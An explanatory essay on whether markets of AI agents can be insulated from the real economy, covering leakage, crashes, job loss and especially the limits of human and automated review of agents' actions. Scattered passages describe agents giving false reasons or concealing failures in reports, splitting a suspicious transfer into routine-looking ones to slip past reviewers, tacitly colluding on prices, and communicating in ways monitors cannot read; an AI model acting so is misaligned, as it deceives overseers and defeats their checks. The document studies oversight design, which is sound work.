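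Such a currency has leaked out of online games. Many publishers have forbidden players to sell game money for real money, but players have sold it anyway. The buyer pays dollars outside the game and the seller hands over the gold inside it, so the sale looks like a gift in the publisher's records. In 2015, after years of fighting such sales in *World of Warcraft*, its publisher Blizzard introduced an official alternative that lets a player buy a token with real money and sell it to another player for gold.

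Firms could evade an agent currency's limits in much the same way. One firm pays another in dollars, and the second firm's agent then buys a worthless report from the first firm's agent for 10,000 credits. The market's ledger records an ordinary purchase. An agent market would have some advantages over a game, since the December paper proposes tying every agent to a legal owner and searching the records for suspicious patterns. That should catch crude cases, but it would be harder to prove that a report was worthless, and banning transfers between agents would make the currency useless for trade. Money will therefore probably leak between the agent market and the real economy, though perhaps slowly enough for the limits to be worth having.

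The investment firm's mistaken report can cause a bad trade even if the agents paid one another in a perfectly closed currency.

### Crashes and quiet failures

The September paper's main precedent for a spillover is the $1 trillion flash crash of May 2010. Tomašev and colleagues describe trading programs that responded to market signals in fractions of a second, and to one another, until their interaction caused an unplanned collapse. The programs' accounts were entitled to trade, so they did not have to break into anything. Prices recovered most of the loss the same afternoon, shortly after a five-second halt in trading of the main stock-index futures contract.

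That halt is encouraging for the circuit breakers in the December paper. Tomašev and colleagues propose that they act in stages, starting with higher fees or speed limits for particular agents and ending with a pause of all non-essential activity. The market would reopen fully only after someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. They also consider a tiny tax on each interaction between agents, which would discourage the rapid requests that can set off a crash, though they warn that the tax has risks. Measures like these reduce spillovers by slowing permitted activity. They would be harder to apply across several linked markets, because agents that cannot sell in one may sell in another.

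Circuit breakers respond to sudden changes, but some spillovers are gradual. The December paper cites research in which pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level by watching the market, without communicating. If agents did this with hotel rooms, travellers would overpay for years and no circuit breaker would trip. Keeping the agents apart would not help much either, because they could still coordinate through prices, which a market can't hide.

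### Jobs

Job loss is slower still. Tomašev and colleagues call it perhaps the most significant challenge of a permeable agent economy. Suppose agents can produce a financial report for $5 that an analyst used to produce for $500, and a firm stops hiring analysts. The report is accurate, leaks nothing, and left through an approved channel. The cheap report causes both the benefit and the harm, so a gate could prevent the harm only by blocking the report.

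According to the September paper, agents will probably threaten jobs in paralegal work, accounting, software development and customer service. New jobs may eventually appear, but in the meantime wages could fall and most of the gains could go to the owners of capital and a small group of skilled workers. Those with more money could also buy better agents, which would win them better deals and make them even richer.

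It is debatable whether insulation should prevent this. Cheaper reports are good for the people who buy them, and governments do not usually wall off a technology because it replaces workers. An open market would displace the same analysts, probably sooner. A gated market could at least limit how much work passes through it and give people time to adjust, but the delay would also postpone the savings. The September paper mostly recommends remedies outside the market. One is training, though the paper notes evidence that retraining displaced workers has significant limits. Another is a stronger safety net, which might include unemployment insurance, benefits that workers keep when they change jobs, and negative income taxes, which pay people whose earnings fall below a set level.

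## Can people check what leaves the market?

The two DeepMind papers by Tomašev and colleagues give people different roles. In September, they called traditional human-in-the-loop oversight "inadequate" for an economy of such speed and scale, and proposed a tiered system instead. AI overseers would watch the market and flag suspicious activity. Automated systems would then freeze an agent or hold a transaction while they gathered the relevant records. Human experts would see only the most complex, novel or high-stakes cases. In December, they wanted a person to approve an agent's outputs before they affect the real world, though they doubted that this would be enough.

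The proposals differ most in how they treat an action that no person has reviewed. The December rule holds the action until a person approves it, while the September rule lets it through unless a machine blocks it. An operator with too few reviewers will therefore have a slow market under the December rule and leakage under the September rule.

### The cost of looking at everything

Suppose a gated market has 1,000 agents, each agent takes 200 outward actions a day, and a reviewer needs two minutes to check each action. Checking all 200,000 actions would take about 6,667 hours a day, or about 833 people working eight hours each without a break. Two minutes may be enough to check a payment, but not a financial report. If every agent also produced one report a day that took two hours to check, the operator would need another 250 people.

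Now suppose an automated filter sends only 1 per cent of the 200,000 daily actions to people. About eight reviewers can handle these. But if 0.1 per cent of all actions are harmful, there are 200 harmful actions a day, and a filter that catches 95 per cent of them lets 10 through without human review.

The filter must also flag no more than about 0.9 per cent of harmless actions to keep the total at 2,000. If it flagged 5 per cent, the operator would need 42 reviewers instead of eight. The calculation assumes, optimistically, that the reviewers stop all 190 harmful actions the filter sends them.

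### Too many requests

Software companies already have more AI-written work than their staff can comfortably check. A developer who wants to change a program submits a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before merging the change into the main version. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools, and used colleagues whose AI use had not changed to account for other trends.

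Developers' output rose by about 12 per cent when they first used AI, then kept growing, and the company came close to its goal in the tenth month. By then each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests. Automated reviewers had begun to cover more pull requests than people did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Yet the rates of undone merges and later fixes stayed flat.

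This finding is encouraging for anyone who wants machines to do most of the checking, but it has several possible explanations. The automated reviewers may have caught what people missed, or human review may never have caught many faults. Developers undo only the mistakes they notice, so some faults may not have surfaced yet. The study covers one company, which He and colleagues consider an unusually favourable place to introduce AI. Its developers also chose when to start using it.

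Other studies of code review have mixed results. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, across 224 organisations, people reviewed a smaller share of AI-assisted pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen for both, to 36 per cent of the early-2024 rate for AI-assisted work and 46 per cent for the rest. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by people working with AI closed without any explicit review. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five coding agents drew more comments on average than human ones. The findings may conflict partly because this last figure counts comments per pull request instead of per thousand lines.

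For a market operator, the doubled workload is probably more informative than the flat rate of undone changes. Developers can test a change before merging it and restore the old version afterwards, but nobody can make a leaked client list secret again. A hotel booking is also often more urgent than a pull request, which can wait until the next day.

### Reviewers who stop looking

Reviewers may also stop scrutinising requests even when they have time to read them. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe how this happens. People come to trust automated output and stop forming their own view of the task, which is known as automation bias. Repeated requests tire them until they approve by reflex, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Eventually they may lose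 the skills they need to judge the work. Reid and colleagues warn that this can go on for a long time before any failure is visible.

Some of the most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of requests if only one in 1,000 were harmful. So Anthropic also had 1,053 paid professional testers work on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one.

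The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6 per cent. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers refused about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. At two minutes a request, a reviewer in the illustrative market would reach the fiftieth request after an hour and 40 minutes.

If the market's eight reviewers did no better than the testers overall, they would stop about 26 of the 190 harmful actions that reached them. The remaining 164 and the 10 that the filter missed would leave the market, for a total of about 174 of the day's 200 harmful actions.

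Adding people to the classifier barely helped either. They refused only six commands it had allowed, which would raise the total caught from 937 to 943. If people and the classifier had failed independently, we would expect people to have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. The numbers are small, but some commands seem to have been hard for both.

Anthropic published these results to justify making the classifier the default, and the testers had nothing of their own at stake. They also had a coding task to finish, whereas a market could employ trained reviewers who did nothing else. Nearly one in 10 of the actions those reviewers saw would be harmful, which should keep them more alert than a long run of harmless requests. So 13.6 per cent is probably too pessimistic for such a team, but its members would know less about what each agent's owner wanted than a Claude Code user knows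 about their own task.

Training may not protect reviewers for long. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that oversight itself wears down the people who do it. It draws on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 account of the "irony of automation", in which operators get less practice as a system does more, and so are less prepared when they have to step in. Someone who spends a year approving agents' financial analyses may no longer be able to write one. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and deliberately slowing them down at important points. Reid and colleagues would also reserve some decisions for people to make from scratch. All of these measures take up reviewers' time, which is already scarce.

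### Reviewers who are misled

A rested reviewer with plenty of time can still approve a harmful action if the agent's description of it is false. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave reasons that had not driven their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures. Groups of agents make this worse because, as Reid and colleagues point out, no single log contains all the reasoning behind a decision. The investment firm's reviewer reads agent A's summary, but the error may lie in a figure that agent C took from a filing. Reid and colleagues also warn that agents under pressure to satisfy a monitor may learn to communicate in ways that people can't read.

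Neither work measures how often misleading accounts deceive reviewers, so the evidence for this problem is weaker than for overload or fatigue. A market would add a motive to mislead reviewers, because the agent that asks for approval, or its owner, profits from getting it. The agent might word requests to suit a particular reviewer, or split one suspicious transfer into 50 that look routine.

The usual defence is to check an agent's claims against records it cannot alter, such as a bank's ledger or the original filing. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) includes such outside evidence in its definition of "verifiable". In the research it reviewed, the evidence that agents can act in more and more settings was more convincing than the evidence that anyone can verify their actions or recover from them. Outside records can show that a payment reached the right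 account, but not that the purchase was sensible.

### Why cheap work makes checking scarce

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turn the shortage of reviewers into a general theory. They expect the cost of automating a task to keep falling as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost of checking the result falls much more slowly, if at all, because it depends on people:

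cost of checking = w × t ÷ S

Here w is the reviewer's wage, t is the time before it is clear whether the work was good, and S is the reviewer's relevant experience. A firm checks the work only if this cost is below its verification budget. A supplier's payment is cheap to check because the bank confirms it in seconds, but investment advice may take a year to prove right or wrong.

Unchecked work becomes a problem when it departs from what people wanted. The theory measures the resulting loss as X = (1 − τ)(1 − s)L, where L is the amount of work agents do, s is the share people can verify, and τ is how closely agents follow human intentions, from 0 to 1. Suppose agents do 100 units of work, people can verify 60 of them, and τ is 0.9. Then X is 0.1 × 0.4 × 100, or 4 units. If agents double their output while τ stays at 0.9 and people can still verify only 60 units, s falls to 0.3 and X more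 than triples to 0.1 × 0.7 × 200, or 14 units.

Catalini and colleagues expect experience to become scarcer too. Junior staff learn by doing routine work, which agents will take over. When senior staff correct an agent, they produce data that trains their replacements. Among their proposed remedies, Catalini and colleagues include simulated practice for new reviewers and liability rules that give firms a reason to spend more on checking.

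AI checking can grow as fast as the work, but Catalini and colleagues warn that a checker may share the weaknesses of the agent it checks. More work then appears verified while the real error rate rises. In the illustrative market, a second filter with the same blind spots as the first would still let all 10 harmful actions through. Reid and colleagues similarly worry that language models judging other models' work may make the same errors or be too agreeable.

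Anthropic's experiment does not settle this dispute. Its classifier did far better than people, but the experimenters had planted the dangerous commands. The experiment did not test whether the classifier would catch a mistake that a similar model had made without detecting it. An operator could buy the checker from a different developer, which would help to the extent that the two developers' models make different mistakes.

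The theory is a set of assumptions about how costs behave, and Catalini and colleagues do not estimate its quantities from data. The rate of undone changes at He and colleagues' company has stayed flat, which so far does not fit the theory's gloomier predictions. Under the theory, some results can also be much easier to check than to produce. For example, a mathematician can check an AI's proof without knowing how the AI found it. Payments and bookings are often easy to check, while reports, advice and negotiated contracts mostly are not. How well human review can work therefore depends a good deal on which of these a market sells.

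### Ways to check less

Tiered review is the main alternative to checking every action. Reid and colleagues would let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions, while people would still review any that are high-impact, irreversible, novel, uncertain or external. In an agent market, everything that crosses the boundary is external, so an operator who followed this list literally would again need 833 reviewers. Tiered review saves labour only if the operator lets some outward actions through without human review and accepts that a few will be harmful.

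Reid and colleagues would also cap each reviewer's workload. When the queue grew too long, the operator would have to slow the agents, pause the less important ones or hire more people. The operator could also slip known bad actions into the queue and count how many the reviewers caught, to test whether they were still paying attention. These measures protect the quality of review but slow the market when it is busiest, which is often when its users most want speed.

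Spending caps limit the damage from actions that everyone misses. If no action could cost more than $100, the 10 that slipped past the filter each day would cost at most $1,000 in direct payments. Anthropic's office market relied on such a budget instead of human sign-off. But a cap rules out large deals, and it doesn't prevent a leaked file, bad advice or thousands of small orders that together move a price. In December, Tomašev and colleagues also suggested making agents deposit a bond before taking on high-consequence tasks. An agent would forfeit the bond if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Bonds would favour large firms because they tie up money, and they would still rely on an AI checker.

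Delays give people time to notice a pattern. A 24-hour delay matters little for an order of office paper but could make a trade on breaking news worthless. Delays also don't reduce the number of actions to review. If 200,000 actions arrive every day and reviewers can check 2,000, the backlog will grow by 198,000 a day however long each action waits. Delays are therefore most useful for sudden bursts and for the few actions that a filter has already flagged.

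An operator can also make transactions reversible, for example by keeping each payment in escrow for a week. Zhu and Cai treat reversible action with human approval as a middle step between an agent that only recommends and one that acts directly. Sellers would have to wait a week for their money, so they would probably charge more or prefer buyers who pay at once. Someone must also discover a mistake before the week ends, and escrow cannot undo the disclosure of a secret.

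Finally, people can review classes of action. A person might approve a rule that lets agents book any refundable hotel room under $200 for named employees, and software would then apply it. If 50 such rules covered the market's business and each took two hours to examine, the initial review would take 100 hours, whereas reviewing single actions would take 6,667 hours every day. Claude Code's users seem to engage more with larger decisions. They reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes but only 3 per cent of its individual requests, although some of those rejections may be matters of taste.

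Approving a plan or rule also has risks. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do. People also write rules that are too broad. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a standing permission for commands, and many of these permissions allowed practically anything. A narrower rule is safer, but if an agent finds an opportunity that the rule's author did not foresee, it has to pass it up or refer it to a person. Finding such opportunities is part of what firms want from agents.

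Class review is better suited to spillovers than approving actions one at a time. A reviewer who sees 300 sell orders individually may find each one reasonable. Someone who reviews the rule behind them can ask what would happen if all 300 agents sold at once, and can limit the total. But the limit would leave some agents holding shares they had good reason to sell.
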